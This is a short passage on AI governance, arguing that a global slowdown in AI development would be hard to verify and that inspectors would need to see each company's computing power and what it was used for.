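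A global slowdown in AI development would be difficult to verify. When Anthropic suggested a mechanism for one, it said that all the leading developers would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company was sincere. Anthropic has since delayed a training run, which is some evidence that it was, but rivals can't rely on a promise they have no way to check. Inspectors would need to see how much computing power each company was using, including companies in China, and what they were using it for. No government has yet set up such a system.
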